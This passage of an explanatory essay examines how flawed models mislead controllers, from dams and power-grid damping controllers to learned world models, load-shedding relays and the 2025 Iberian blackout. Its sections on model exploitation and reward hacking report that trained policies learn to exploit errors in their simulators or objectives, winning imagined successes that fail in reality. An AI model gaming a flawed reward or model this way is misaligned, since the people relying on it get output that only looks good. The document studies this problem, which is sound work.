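The two invented fishery models from the previous section fit this definition. The model that halved the growth rate forecasts badly but ranks all the fixed stock sizes in the right order. The model that forecast perfectly at a stock of 30 predicts growth of only 4.7 at a stock of 50, so it ranks 30 above 50, although 50 is better.

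The paper proves that a reversal always exists in any set that contains some policy and every small adjustment of it. The only exceptions are when the two models rank every pair of policies the same way or when one of them assigns all policies the same value.

Suppose a policy for the dam has two settings, one for how readily it releases water in a wet week and one for a dry week. In reality, raising the first by one small unit increases the policy's value by 3, and raising the second increases it by 1. Under the controller's model, the increases are 3 and 2. If the first setting goes up by one unit and the second goes down by two, the true value rises by 3 − 2 = 1, while the value under the model falls by 4 − 3 = 1. The new policy is therefore better in reality but worse under the model. A change like this exists whenever the two sets of slopes, here (3, 1) and (3, 2), point in different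 directions. The paper shows that if they point the same way throughout the set of policies, the true and modelled values rank all policies identically.

Limiting the controller to good policies doesn't help, because the proof also works for the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best. But the theorem only guarantees that some reversed pair exists, which isn't enough to make the controller's final choice bad. The two policies may differ only slightly, and the controller may never consider either of them.

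In reward hacking, by contrast, the model is right but the objective is wrong, because the score omits something that matters. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that on rich sets of policies, any two reward functions that differ in a meaningful way will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their proof relied on a policy's value being a simple weighted sum of the rewards. The value depends on a model's probabilities in a much more complicated way, so the 2026 paper needed a new proof, which covers both cases. Any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking, but some cases of reward hacking cannot be rewritten as model exploitation. For example, if the reward depends only on which button the controller presses, no error about what happens next can change the ranking of policies.

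The two problems also seem to differ when there are only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues' theorem, with a small correction, guarantees that a safe and meaningfully different substitute for the reward always exists, but the 2026 paper found no such guarantee for models. This is little cause for alarm in the paper's counterexample, where no meaningfully different model exists because every possible model ranks the three policies correctly. Whether a guarantee exists under other conditions is an open question.

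### How far ahead a flawed model can safely look

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper adds a tolerance, ε. A reversal then counts only if each model prefers its own favourite by more than ε. The size of the model error, δ, is the largest share of probability that the two models assign to different next states, taken over every state and every action. If each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before it, the controller's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no reversal larger than ε can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most:

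H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For a tolerated reversal of 1, which is the largest reward a controller can get in one step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so a horizon about ten times as long requires a model a hundred times as accurate. A dam controller that makes one decision a day and looks a year ahead would need an error below about 1 in 130,000.

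The paper's own test case has two states, which in a pump version are working and broken. The pump earns 1 a day while it works. It has a safe setting and a risky one that breaks it permanently with a probability of 0.01 a day, but the model swaps the two settings. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe setting is worth 11 and the risky one 11/(1 + 10 × 0.01) = 10, so following the model loses exactly 1. At a horizon of 101, the safe setting is worth 101 and the risky one 50.5, so the same 1% error loses half of what the pump could earn. The loss in this case matches the formula exactly, so improving the formula would require knowing more than ε and δ.

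The theorem covers only systems with a finite number of states, all visible to the controller, whereas a grid's state varies continuously and is partly hidden. Its δ is a worst-case figure, so if the model is completely wrong about one action in one rare state, δ is 1. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon then drops to 2, however accurate the model is elsewhere. Measuring δ on a real grid would mean trying every action in the conditions that operators work to avoid.

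The formula can also be far too pessimistic. In two small examples from the paper, both with an effective horizon of 10, it allowed for reversals of 8.8 and 8.5, but the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35. It is more useful for showing how quickly the required accuracy rises with the horizon than for choosing the settings of an actual controller.

Some controllers learn both the dynamics and the reward from data. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and Goldblum (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derived limits on the damage that errors in both can cause. They also found that random reward errors that average to zero make training noisier but don't bias it. More simulated trials reduce that noise but wouldn't remove a consistent error in one direction.

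### What happens in learned models

Researchers have seen controllers exploit learned models in games, puzzles and robot tasks, most of them simulated. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the term "model exploitation" became standard after Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) and a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues. Control engineers had long worried about the same problem, which they called "model bias".

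*A Plan or an Adversarial Example* (2026) follows the process round by round, using learned models that other researchers had released. One of its planners, the cross-entropy method, draws many random action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, draws new ones close to them, and repeats. On both tasks shown, the plan's predicted cost kept falling from round to round, but its true cost eventually stopped falling or rose, so further planning was useless or harmful.

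A similar gap appears in trained policies. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) compares agents that try out their own actions with agents that don't. The second group kept assigning high values to behaviour that earned little real reward, because without acting in the real environment they had no way to find out that their estimates were too high.

The clearest sign that such errors are hard to detect comes from *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), which trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of a ten-character battle game. The policy won 70.2% of the real games it played on one of the two sides, so training in a flawed model can work well. But the policy also came to exploit the model's errors. It was learning to stop fighting, and its real kills and deaths fell along with its real wins. None of the measurements made inside the model tracked this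 decline, which showed up only in real games.

The researchers then repeatedly retrained the model on the policy's latest real games, which corrected it in the situations the policy was reaching. This raised the real win rate by 9.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 3.5 to 14.7. The 2025 planning study proposes a similar method, which runs the planner's chosen actions in the true simulator and adds the results to the training data. Both methods rely on being able to fail in the real environment without serious consequences, which a grid operator can't do.

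Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, tried to repair a model without new data from the environment. Their method shows a judge two imagined sequences and asks which is more physically realistic. A judge asked instead which sequence solves a maze better may well pick one that goes through a wall, because it is faster, and so reinforce the error. The method asks its questions where several versions of the model disagree most, since exploitation tends to happen where data are thin. With 1,600 answers, the model's accuracy on the smallest mazes rose from 83.8% to 96.5%, against 89.7% when the questions were spread evenly. They didn't test whether a controller would still exploit the repaired model. The method also depends on mistakes that people can spot at a glance, such as an object passing through a wall, and nobody can see by eye that a simulated grid has too much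 damping.

Results on long imagined sequences are mixed. *WoVR* (2026) reports that robot policies trained on long sequences learned to pursue successes that existed only in the model, because early errors had corrupted the rest of the sequence. Starting the imagined sequences close to the decisive moments of a task reduced this problem. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), the predictions of a standard type of model began to degrade at around step 50 in several tests, and by step 100 they were badly corrupted on all three of the longest tasks shown. With a better-trained model, though, longer imagined sequences gave better policies throughout the range tested. This fits the safe-horizon formula, in which a more accurate model allows a longer horizon.

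### Replanning from fresh measurements

Control engineers can answer much of this by pointing out that a predictive controller replans from a fresh measurement at every step, so its errors don't have time to build up. Daily gauge readings kept the error from the dam's unmodelled leak small in the same way.

The controller in *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans with a learned model and replans at every step. On one task, swinging up a simulated two-part pendulum, the rewards the model predicted were close to those the controller earned, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The researchers think the short planning horizon and the replanning probably explain this, and they note that their models may be less accurate on other tasks.

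A horizon can also be too short. In the first section's example, looking only two days ahead was not enough to prevent the flood. A designer may have to choose between a horizon that is too short to include the danger and one that is too long for the model to predict reliably.

Replanning also fails when the measurements agree with the model until it is too late. Suppose the same dam's lake is at 80, with a capacity of 100, and inflows of 4, 4, 30 and 14 are on the way. This time the controller is set to keep the lake as full as possible for the town, and its model wrongly assumes the river can carry 20 a day without flooding, when the real limit is 10.

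| Day | Inflow | Release with the wrong limit (20) | Lake at day's end | Release with the right limit (10) | Lake at day's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 80 | 4 | 80 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 80 | 8 | 76 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 96 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 (4 above the true limit) | 100 | 10 | 100 |

The controller with the wrong limit replans every morning, and each time the gauge shows exactly the level that the model predicted. The error concerns flows that the river has not yet carried, so no reading reveals it before the fourth day. The optimiser has put off the release because the wrong limit allows the delay.

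A model can fail to use evidence that is present in its measurements. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) describes a test of DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model and trains its policy inside it. After the agent had learned to make a simulated two-legged figure walk, the researchers made the floor more slippery, and its actual reward fell from about 650 to about 200. They then gave the model five observations from the slippery floor, but its predictions of what would follow did not reflect the change. The model might have done better with more observations.

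Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that kept driving on a public road with a pedestrian trapped underneath. The car was still using its sensors, but its model of the scene did not include the trapped pedestrian. Updating a plan is of little use if the model cannot represent the fact that matters.

A learned controller may not replan at all. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes planning with a model from training a policy inside one. A planner uses the model for every decision, so correcting the model improves its next action. A trained policy may never use the model again. It still receives fresh measurements, but it responds to them as it learned to in the simulator, so correcting the simulator has no effect until someone retrains the policy.

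## Feedback loops missing from the model

A controller that reads a gauge can correct many of its model's errors, as the dam's controller did with the unmodelled leak. But the effects of each correction can feed back to the controller in ways the model leaves out, and the correction may then enlarge the deviation it was meant to remove.

### How a late correction makes things worse

Suppose the dam's controller tries to hold the lake at 80 million cubic metres. Inflow normally matches the town's demand, and each day the controller releases an extra K times the measured excess. If the lake is low, the excess is negative and the controller releases less than usual. With an up-to-date reading, the lake follows this rule:

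excess tomorrow = excess today − K × excess today = (1 − K) × excess today

The excess dies away as long as 1 − K lies between −1 and 1, so any K between 0 and 2 works. Now suppose each reading reaches the controller a day late:

excess tomorrow = excess today − K × excess yesterday

The table follows a cloudburst that adds 1 million cubic metres on day 0, with K at 1.2.

| Day | Up-to-date reading | One day late | Two days late |
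|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.16 | −1.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.52 | −2.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.91 | −2.36 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.29 | −0.68 |
| 8 | 0 | −1.01 | 2.44 |
| 9 | 0 | −2.55 | 5.27 |

If readings arrive a day late, the lake is almost back to normal on day 2, but the controller uses the day 1 reading, which shows an excess of 1, and removes another 1.2. It then responds to a shortage that has already begun to ease, overcorrects again, and the cycle continues.

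To find the limit on K, suppose the excess is multiplied by some number z each day. The delayed rule then requires z² = z − K. When K is above a quarter, only complex numbers solve this equation, and their size is √K. In practice the excess swings back and forth, and the size of the swing is multiplied by √K each day. The swing dies away only if K is below 1. At exactly 1 the excess repeats the pattern 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever, and at 1.2 it grows by about 10% a day. For a delay of d days, the limit is:

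K < 2 × sin(π / (4d + 2))

This gives 2 with no delay, 1 with one day, about 0.62 with two days and 0.15 with ten.

A designer whose model omits the delay would simulate K = 1.2, get the results in the first column of the table, and approve that value. A weaker correction would be safer. With K = 0.25, the lake stays stable with readings up to five days old, but removing 90% of an excess takes eight days even with fresh readings. That may be too slow if a second storm follows the first.

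### Controllers that tune themselves

A designer who doesn't know the right K can let an adaptive controller find it by adjusting its own settings, called gains, while it runs. In one common design, the designer specifies how the system should respond to commands, and the controller changes its gains until the real response matches. By 1980 researchers had proved several such controllers stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the basic form of the system, including how sharply its response falls off for very fast signals.

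In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed what can happen when that assumption is false. They simulated a system that the controller treated as a single slow response, but the system also had a faster, well-damped part that the controller's design left out. Control engineers call such parts unmodelled dynamics, and every physical system has some.

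The controller had two gains, one multiplying the command and the other multiplying the measured output. Each gain changed at a rate equal to the error times the signal that the gain multiplied. If the error and the signal oscillate at the same frequency, their product usually doesn't average to zero (a sine wave times itself averages a half), so the gain keeps drifting in one direction while the oscillation lasts.

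In one simulation, the command included an oscillation of about 2.6 cycles a second. At that frequency the real system's response lagged by half a cycle, so every correction pushed in the wrong direction, and the output eventually grew out of control. At half that frequency, the lag was smaller and the system stayed stable.

Designers can restrict the commands they send but can't choose the disturbances, so Rohrs and colleagues held the command constant and added a small oscillation to the output, at the frequency that had caused no trouble before. The output appeared to settle into a small steady ripple, but the gain on the measured output kept drifting until the system became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect, and they found no safe frequency. The time to failure was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remained in the output, so halving that disturbance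 quadruples the time. A short test with small disturbances would therefore not reveal the problem.

Their equations show why the gain could drift so far. To follow a constant command in this example, the gain on the command only has to be 0.5 greater than the strength of the feedback. A feedback strength of 0.65 works with a command gain of 1.15, and 5 works with 5.5. All such pairs follow a constant command equally well, so a small persistent error can push the controller along the whole line of them. In the simplified model, the system is stable at any feedback strength, but with the faster part included, it becomes unstable once the strength passes about 17.

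Rohrs and colleagues concluded that nobody could use the existing adaptive control algorithms with confidence in practical designs. They were right about those algorithms but too pessimistic about adaptive control in general. A timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) shows that researchers modified the algorithms to counter the instabilities, and that adaptive control later came into wide industrial use. Common remedies are to stop adjusting the gains when the error is no larger than the expected noise, or to keep the gains within fixed limits. But a later thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, describes finding useful stability margins, which measure how much model error a controller can tolerate, as a long-standing open problem. It offers a solution for linear systems whose whole state the controller can measure, but a power grid is nonlinear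 and its state is only partly measured.

### Damping one swing and feeding another

The same kind of failure has happened on a real grid with a conventional controller. In the 1970s, engineers saw several weakly damped swings, at about 0.3 cycles a second, on the alternating-current lines between the Pacific Northwest and California. BPA designed a controller to oppose them by slightly varying the power on the direct-current line from Celilo to Sylmar. The controller would respond to how fast the power on the alternating-current lines was changing, according to *Small-Signal Modulation of the Pacific HVDC Intertie*, a BPA conference paper. Simulations predicted that it would add considerable damping.

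Engineers installed a prototype in 1978. It damped the north–south swings considerably but made faster swings worse, and they eventually turned it off. Trudnowski (2026), in *Thirty Years after 1996*, says it mainly worsened a swing centred on British Columbia, which today has a frequency of 0.5 to 0.72 cycles a second. He dates the first measurements of more than one north–south swing to a 1981 paper, so engineers in 1978 probably knew little about the grid's other swings.

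In *Design and Implementation of a Wide-Area Damping Controller*, Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues read the old reports and interviewed the engineers who had run the project. They traced the problem to the controller's input signal, which came from one local measurement. The relation between the controller's action and that signal contained a right-half-plane zero, which acts much like a delay because the response falls further behind as the swing gets faster.

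A controller that acts late can damp a slow swing but make a faster one worse. If a weak damping controller acts τ seconds late on a swing of f cycles per second, the damping it adds is multiplied by cos(2πfτ). With a half-second delay, a swing at 0.3 cycles per second still gets 59% of the intended damping, but at 0.6 cycles per second the factor is −0.31, so the controller removes damping. A model that included only the slow swing would predict only the improvement.

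Between 2010 and 2018, Sandia National Laboratories, Montana Tech and BPA developed a successor that measured the frequency at both ends of the swing. Its sensors stamped each reading with satellite time, so the controller could compare northern and southern frequencies from the same instant and vary the line's power in proportion to the difference. The designers capped the variation at 125 megawatts, on a line rated at 3,220. According to Power Magazine, the controller treated readings more than 150 milliseconds old as obsolete. By the formula above, a 150-millisecond delay leaves 93% of the damping at 0.4 cycles a second and 59% at 1 cycle a second, the top of the range the controller was designed to act on.

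On 29 September 2016 the team tested the new controller on the live grid. They created a disturbance by briefly connecting a giant braking resistor at the Chief Joseph dam, first with the controller off and then with it on. The damping ratio of the main north–south swing rose from 11.2% to 15.7%, so each swing was about 37% as large as the one before instead of 49%. The other swings also improved slightly. A supervisory system monitored the sensors, the delays and the grid, and would smoothly reduce the controller's signal to zero if any of them left its permitted range. The result supports the diagnosis of the earlier failure, but it comes from a short series of tests under one day's conditions. Trudnowski reports that the controller is not currently operating. He thinks such wide-area controls give the grid some extra margin but have a limited effect.

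Around the 1980s, utilities on the western grid replaced the slow equipment that feeds current to generators' magnets with fast electronic versions, to help generators stay in step after a fault. Like automatic generation control in 1996, the new equipment did its job but weakened the damping of slow swings. Utilities then added stabilisers, which restore damping by acting through the same equipment. The damping stops when that equipment or the stabiliser reaches its limit, which Trudnowski notes often happens when the grid needs damping most.

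### People and devices that respond

People's behaviour, unlike a grid's physics, depends on what they expect a controller to do. Robert Lucas argued in the 1970s that a pattern in past data can break down once a government bases its policy on it, because people formed their habits under the old policy and change them under the new one. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Suppose the dam's records show that the town and its farms use 4 a day. A new controller keeps the lake full through several dry summers, and farmers respond by planting thirstier crops. Demand rises to 5, and the next long drought does more damage than it would have before. The designers could not have learned this from the records, which come from years when the water sometimes ran short and farmers planted accordingly.

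Electricity prices can create a faster loop. Suppose, using invented figures, that a utility sets each hour's price from the cost of meeting the previous hour's demand. Every extra 100 megawatts of demand raises the price by $2 per megawatt-hour, and customers use 10 megawatts less for each extra dollar. A one-hour surge of 100 megawatts raises the price by $2, which cuts demand to 20 megawatts below normal an hour later. The price then falls to 40 cents below normal, demand rises to 4 megawatts above normal, and the swing soon disappears.

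Now customers install devices that follow the price automatically, and their response grows from 10 megawatts per dollar to 60. Making customers more responsive may even have been the purpose of the scheme. The same surge now leads to swings of −120, 144 and then −173 megawatts. The pricing rule hasn't changed, but the loop is unstable because the product of the two responses (0.02 dollars per megawatt × 60 megawatts per dollar = 1.2) now exceeds 1. If the utility moved the price only halfway towards the new cost each hour, each swing would shrink to a tenth of the last, so this more cautious rule would have worked for both kinds of customer.

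Devices can also synchronize. Suppose a region has 100,000 electric heaters of 5 kilowatts each, and on a cold day each one runs a quarter of the time. Because they switch on at different times, together they draw about 125 megawatts. To reduce the evening peak, a controller switches them all off for two hours. By then nearly every house is too cold, so when the controller releases the heaters, they start together and draw about 500 megawatts. A similar surge follows outages in cold weather, and grid engineers call it cold load pickup. A model based on the average consumption of a heater would predict 125 megawatts and miss the surge.

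Electric cars could do the same every night. If 100,000 cars each draw 7 kilowatts and their software starts charging the moment a cheap rate begins, demand jumps by 700 megawatts. If the utility responds by moving the cheap rate to a quieter hour, the jump moves too. Letting each device start at a random time within a few hours would spread the demand.

Automated demand can also smooth a grid's load. In its model of a cold week in Europe, RAND included software that shifts consumption to cheaper hours. The software had little effect on prices, but it improved energy reserves and prevented sharp fluctuations in demand. Whether such software steadies the grid depends largely on whether the devices act at different times.

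### Many controllers on one grid

Other operators also respond to what a controller does. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, found that a simulated grid began to perform worse as more operators adopted AI. It adapted another group's model of a grid as a game between two kinds of player. Generators choose how much power to produce and want low costs. Load aggregators, which buy power for groups of customers, choose how much to consume. The model heavily penalizes both when total production doesn't match total consumption.

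At each step the simulation picks one operator at random to revise its choice, unless a simulated network failure has cut that operator off. The operator usually picks the most profitable option but sometimes picks a worse one. The score for the whole grid is the customers' total benefits minus the generators' costs and the penalty for any mismatch. The best runs approached a score of 0. Others fell to a stable level around −4.5 million, and no run that settled there returned to a score near 0.

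Tapia and colleagues represented AI by giving some operators one of four advantages at a time: a wider range of options, more frequent turns, fewer network failures, or a greater tendency to pick the best option. They ran the simulation 50 times, for 1,000 steps each, for every advantage and level of adoption. Only the wider range of options led to the drop. It let operators choose any level of output or consumption, while the others could move only a little from their current level.

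| Operators of each kind with the wider range | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | A slow, steady rise to about −15,000 |
| 3 | A faster rise to about −16,000, and fairly stable |
| 6, 10 or 12 | A still faster rise, after which more and more runs fell towards −4.5 million |

An operator with the full range occasionally made a bad change that was also very large. The next operator often couldn't offset it, because that operator was the wrong kind, could only make small changes, or made a mistake of its own. Operators without AI also made mistakes, but small ones that others easily absorbed. In this model, operators without AI don't have to interpret anyone's moves, and their own small moves act as a buffer, contrary to RAND's article for general readers.

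Restricting the AI operators to small moves removed the instability, but the score then settled at about −970,000, far better than −4.5 million but far worse than the −15,000 that a few unrestricted operators achieved. Limiting the size of each move therefore has a drawback.

The simulation gives only weak evidence about AI in particular. Nothing in it learns, and the operators labeled "AI" simply have more options. Tapia and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the results of the model they started from. In their version, the drop appeared before they added any AI, when every operator had the full range. The simulation also has no overloaded lines, so it can't produce a cascade of disconnections like the one that blacked out Spain and Portugal in April 2025. The mechanism is still plausible on a real grid, where a large mistake is dangerous if no other operator can move far enough, or soon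 enough, to offset it.

### Are complex systems too hard to control?

Failures like these support a broader, more pessimistic argument that simple attempts to control traffic, ecosystems and financial markets often backfire, because these systems consist of many interacting parts that adapt to one another and to the controller. For example, a new motorway built to relieve congestion can attract so many drivers that traffic becomes worse than before. A predator brought into a park to eat an invasive species can also eat the native ones.

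On this view, the usual engineering methods don't solve the problem. Making each part more reliable doesn't help when the trouble comes from how the parts interact. Dividing the system into modules fails because the parts adapt across the boundaries, and adding spare parts makes the system harder to analyse. People who accept the argument recommend starting with a small system that is already safe and growing it, avoiding self-reinforcing loops, using varied controllers instead of many copies of one, and in some cases not building the system.

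One objection to the pessimistic argument is that engineers run many complicated systems successfully, including continental power grids. The argument's examples are also a biased sample, since they would not include a motorway that reduced congestion as planned.

The history of the western North American grid is a fair test and gives some support to both sides. According to Trudnowski, engineers in 1996 knew of two north–south swings, but their main hypothesis about which was more troublesome was wrong. They had no synchronised measurements across the whole grid. Since then BPA has routinely sent small test signals through the direct-current line and briefly connected the braking resistor to measure how well the swings die away. By 2026 Trudnowski could list five major swings, with their frequencies and the regions involved in each. But it took a major blackout to prompt this investment,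 and the damping problems began to ease around 2015 partly for a reason unrelated to the measurements. More solar power in southern California had changed the flow on the lines connecting it to the north.

Measurements of a system stay useful for longer when its parts don't adapt to the controller. A power swing between Alberta and California doesn't adapt to a damping controller, so engineers can measure it this year and mostly rely on the result next year. Price-following software or a rival operator can change as soon as the controller does, and old measurements then lose much of their value. The pessimistic argument is therefore much stronger for prices and competing operators than for the physics of the lines, and it gets stronger as more devices on the grid respond automatically.

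### Looking for missing loops before deployment

Engineers can search systematically for missing loops using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). It is based on the engineer Nancy Leveson's theory that accidents happen when the people and devices controlling a system fail to keep it within safe limits, which can occur even if no part breaks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes the four steps of STPA.

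The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. For the dam, the losses are a flooded town and dry taps. The hazards include a river flow above 10 and a lake above 100.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, with every controller, every action it can take and every measurement it receives. For the dam, they start with the controller, the gates, the lake and the gauge. They should then add the staff who can override the controller, a second dam on a tributary, the farmers, and the market where the dam's electricity is sold. If a release of water affects one of these in a way that in turn affects the lake or the river, the analysts have found a feedback loop and can check whether the controller's model includes it.

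In the third step of STPA, the analysts consider four ways each control action could be unsafe. In the final step they look for causes of each. These may lie anywhere around the control loop, including in the controller's rule, its model, the sensors, the equipment that carries out the controller's commands, or another controller.

| How a release can be unsafe | Example at the dam | Possible cause |
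|---|---|---|
| Not made when needed | The gates stay almost shut before a storm | The model overstates how much the river can carry |
| Made when it should not be | The controller releases 8 while the tributary is already high | The model leaves out the second dam |
| Made at the wrong time | Extra water goes out after the lake has already fallen | The reading is a day old |
| Continued for the wrong length of time | The release goes on after the storm, and the town later runs short | The gate sticks, and its sensor reports the command instead of the gate's position |

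Only the last example involves broken equipment. An analysis that asked only which parts might fail would probably miss the other three.

Barrett and colleagues report that STPA has found hazards in conventional systems that other common methods missed, and they cite a 2025 study with a similar result for a system containing AI. They didn't compare it with other methods themselves, and they know of no hazard analysis that is guaranteed to find every hazard. They also developed lists of AI-related causes to prompt analysts, but only for systems containing AI that a person or organisation controls. The lists don't yet cover an AI that is itself the controller, or several systems that affect one another, the cases that matter most for a learned controller on a grid.

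STPA also doesn't calculate anything. Its third question would lead an analyst to ask how old the dam's reading might be, but the analyst would need the delay formula to show that K = 1.2 is unsafe with a day-old reading. An analysis of the 1978 damping controller could have drawn a line from Celilo to the generators in British Columbia, since they were on the same grid. But the analyst would still have needed a model of that swing or a careful test to find out that the controller would weaken the generators' damping.

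## Automatic protections that can worsen a power emergency

Engineers could switch off the 1978 damping controller once they saw that it was making some swings worse. They have no time to intervene when a protective relay acts in an emergency, because it opens a switch within a fraction of a second of a measurement crossing a threshold. Engineers chose the threshold and the response to suit the grid they knew. If the grid has changed since then, a relay can work as intended and still make the emergency worse.

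All the protections in this section followed fixed rules that people had written, and none was a learned system. The evidence comes mostly from measurements on real grids.

### Disconnecting customers who export power

Load shedding disconnects customers in steps, for example one block at 49 hertz and the next at a slightly lower frequency. In the traditional design, each relay measures the frequency but not the direction of power flow through its circuit, which was safe as long as every circuit drew power from the grid.

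Some circuits no longer draw power from the grid on sunny days. If the homes on a circuit use 10 megawatts while their solar panels produce 13, the circuit exports 3. If an automatic protection disconnects that circuit during a power shortage, it removes 10 megawatts of consumption and 13 of generation, so the shortage grows by 3.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this can affect a whole scheme. A plant has failed, leaving a shortage of 100 megawatts, and the scheme can disconnect four blocks of customers. A negative number means that the block exports power.

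| Relay trips at | Evening: block draws | Shortage left | Sunny midday: block draws | Shortage left | Shortage left if relays never disconnect an exporting block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.0 Hz | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 48.8 Hz | 40 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 48.6 Hz | 40 | 0 (20 to spare) | −20 | 70 | 50 |
| 48.4 Hz | Not needed | 0 | −30 | 100 | 50 |

In the evening, disconnecting three blocks of customers is enough to stop the frequency from falling. At midday, the relays disconnect every customer in the scheme, and the shortage is still as large as it was at the start. The third disconnection at midday makes the frequency fall faster, which triggers the fourth.

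South Australia came close to these midday conditions in 2020. Ho and Riesz, of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid there, describe the problem in *Distributed PV Integration*. Customers in the state typically use between 1,000 and 2,000 megawatts, and by June 2021 they had about 1,600 megawatts of small-scale solar. At 13:36 on 7 November 2020, all the circuits in the load-shedding scheme together drew a net total of only 12 megawatts. At about that time, the circuits on the local distribution networks were exporting a net 60 megawatts, so the positive total came entirely from larger customers connected elsewhere. The distribution circuits remained net exporters for almost two hours, and about half of the frequency steps on those networks were exporting.

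The solar panels added to the danger. A 2016 survey of manufacturers' settings found that roughly 10–15% of installed solar systems switch off when the frequency falls to 49 hertz, when load shedding also begins. Almost 1,200 megawatts of solar was running that afternoon, so a fall to 49 hertz could have removed up to 180 megawatts more generation.

A single link with two circuits joined South Australia to the rest of the eastern Australian grid, and over the previous decade the state had unexpectedly separated from the grid about once every two years. If a separation happens while the state is importing power, load shedding is the main defence. No separation occurred that afternoon, so the scheme was not tested, and the harm that load shedding would have done is a calculation based on the measured −60 megawatts.

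The most direct remedy is a relay that measures the direction of flow and does not trip while its circuit is exporting. Australian engineers call this dynamic arming. Ho and Riesz forecast that without it, net load on the distribution circuits could fall to −470 megawatts by 2025, and that dynamic arming could add up to 620 megawatts to the load available for shedding. Many sites need a new or upgraded relay, so the plan was to start with the circuits that export most.

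Blocking the relays prevents the harm but doesn't bring back the missing load. The table's last column shows 50 megawatts left. Ho and Riesz estimated that the state needs 800 to 1,200 megawatts of load to shed, and that all the measures under way would provide 250 or less at the worst times. The other measures included adding about 200 megawatts of new customers to the scheme and limiting imports over the link.

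Unlike the old relays, which relied on engineers' knowledge of how customers used to behave, the import limit is based on current conditions. A computer measures how much load the relays could shed at that moment, then uses this, along with current solar generation, fast-responding reserves and the inertia of the large spinning generators, to calculate how much power the state can safely import. In simulations of conditions during 2020, the limits removed every case in which losing the link would probably have led to a cascade of failures, and most of the merely risky cases. However, the state sometimes has to import less power than the link can carry.

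AEMO's *Adapting and managing Under Frequency Load Shedding at times of low demand* reports that dynamic arming was introduced in South Australia in May 2021, in collaboration with SA Power Networks, which runs the local network. Its latest entry for the state, from May 2024, is an assessment of how much emergency response the state needs. The document does not say how many relays had the new function by 2026.

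AEMO has also sent reports on the problem to network companies in Victoria, Queensland and New South Wales. In 2023 it examined blocking in Victoria at the level of high-voltage lines that supply whole districts, smaller local lines, and individual customers with smart meters. The level matters because one area's exports can mask another's consumption. If one street draws 5 megawatts and the next exports 8, a relay that serves both must leave both connected, while separate relays could still disconnect the first.

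AEMO found the problem in South Australia before any separation had exposed it. The growth of solar was on record, AEMO measured the circuits, and its 2020 review of frequency risks examined how solar affected load shedding.

### How Spanish operators damped one problem and fed another

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and restoring it took up to 16 hours in some regions. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, and published its final report in March 2026. The accompanying briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls the event the first blackout of its kind, caused by excessive voltage. The panel found several interacting causes, none of which explains the collapse alone.

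High voltage often occurs on lightly loaded lines. A long transmission line produces reactive power, which raises the voltage, and also absorbs some. The amount it produces depends on the voltage, while the amount it absorbs depends on the square of the current. If the current halves at the same voltage, the line absorbs a quarter as much reactive power but produces as much as before. A line that holds the voltage down when heavily loaded can therefore raise it when lightly loaded.

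Shortly after noon, power and voltage in Spain began to swing at about 0.6 cycles a second, and at 12:19 a slower swing of 0.2 cycles a second spread across the European grid. As agreed in advance, operators in Spain and France reconnected transmission lines, reduced Spain's exports, and set the direct-current link to France to carry constant power. The swings died away, but the voltage rose because the reconnected lines produced more reactive power and lower exports left the lines more lightly loaded.

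The way Spain cut its exports strengthened this effect. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the grid operator's own account, explains that the market picked the cheapest offers to reduce output, mostly from solar plants in the south. Their power had been crossing much of the country on its way to France, so the cut unloaded many lines at once.

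The swings had also pulled the voltage down, so operators had disconnected shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. When the voltage rose again, they began reconnecting the reactors, but someone had to decide on and carry out each operation. At 12:32 only about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was connected.

The agreed measures were a sound response to swings on a grid with plenty of voltage control, and Red Eléctrica still maintains that they were necessary. The voltage stayed within Spain's limits while the measures took effect, but they used up much of the margin the grid would need a few minutes later.

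### Three losses in about 20 seconds

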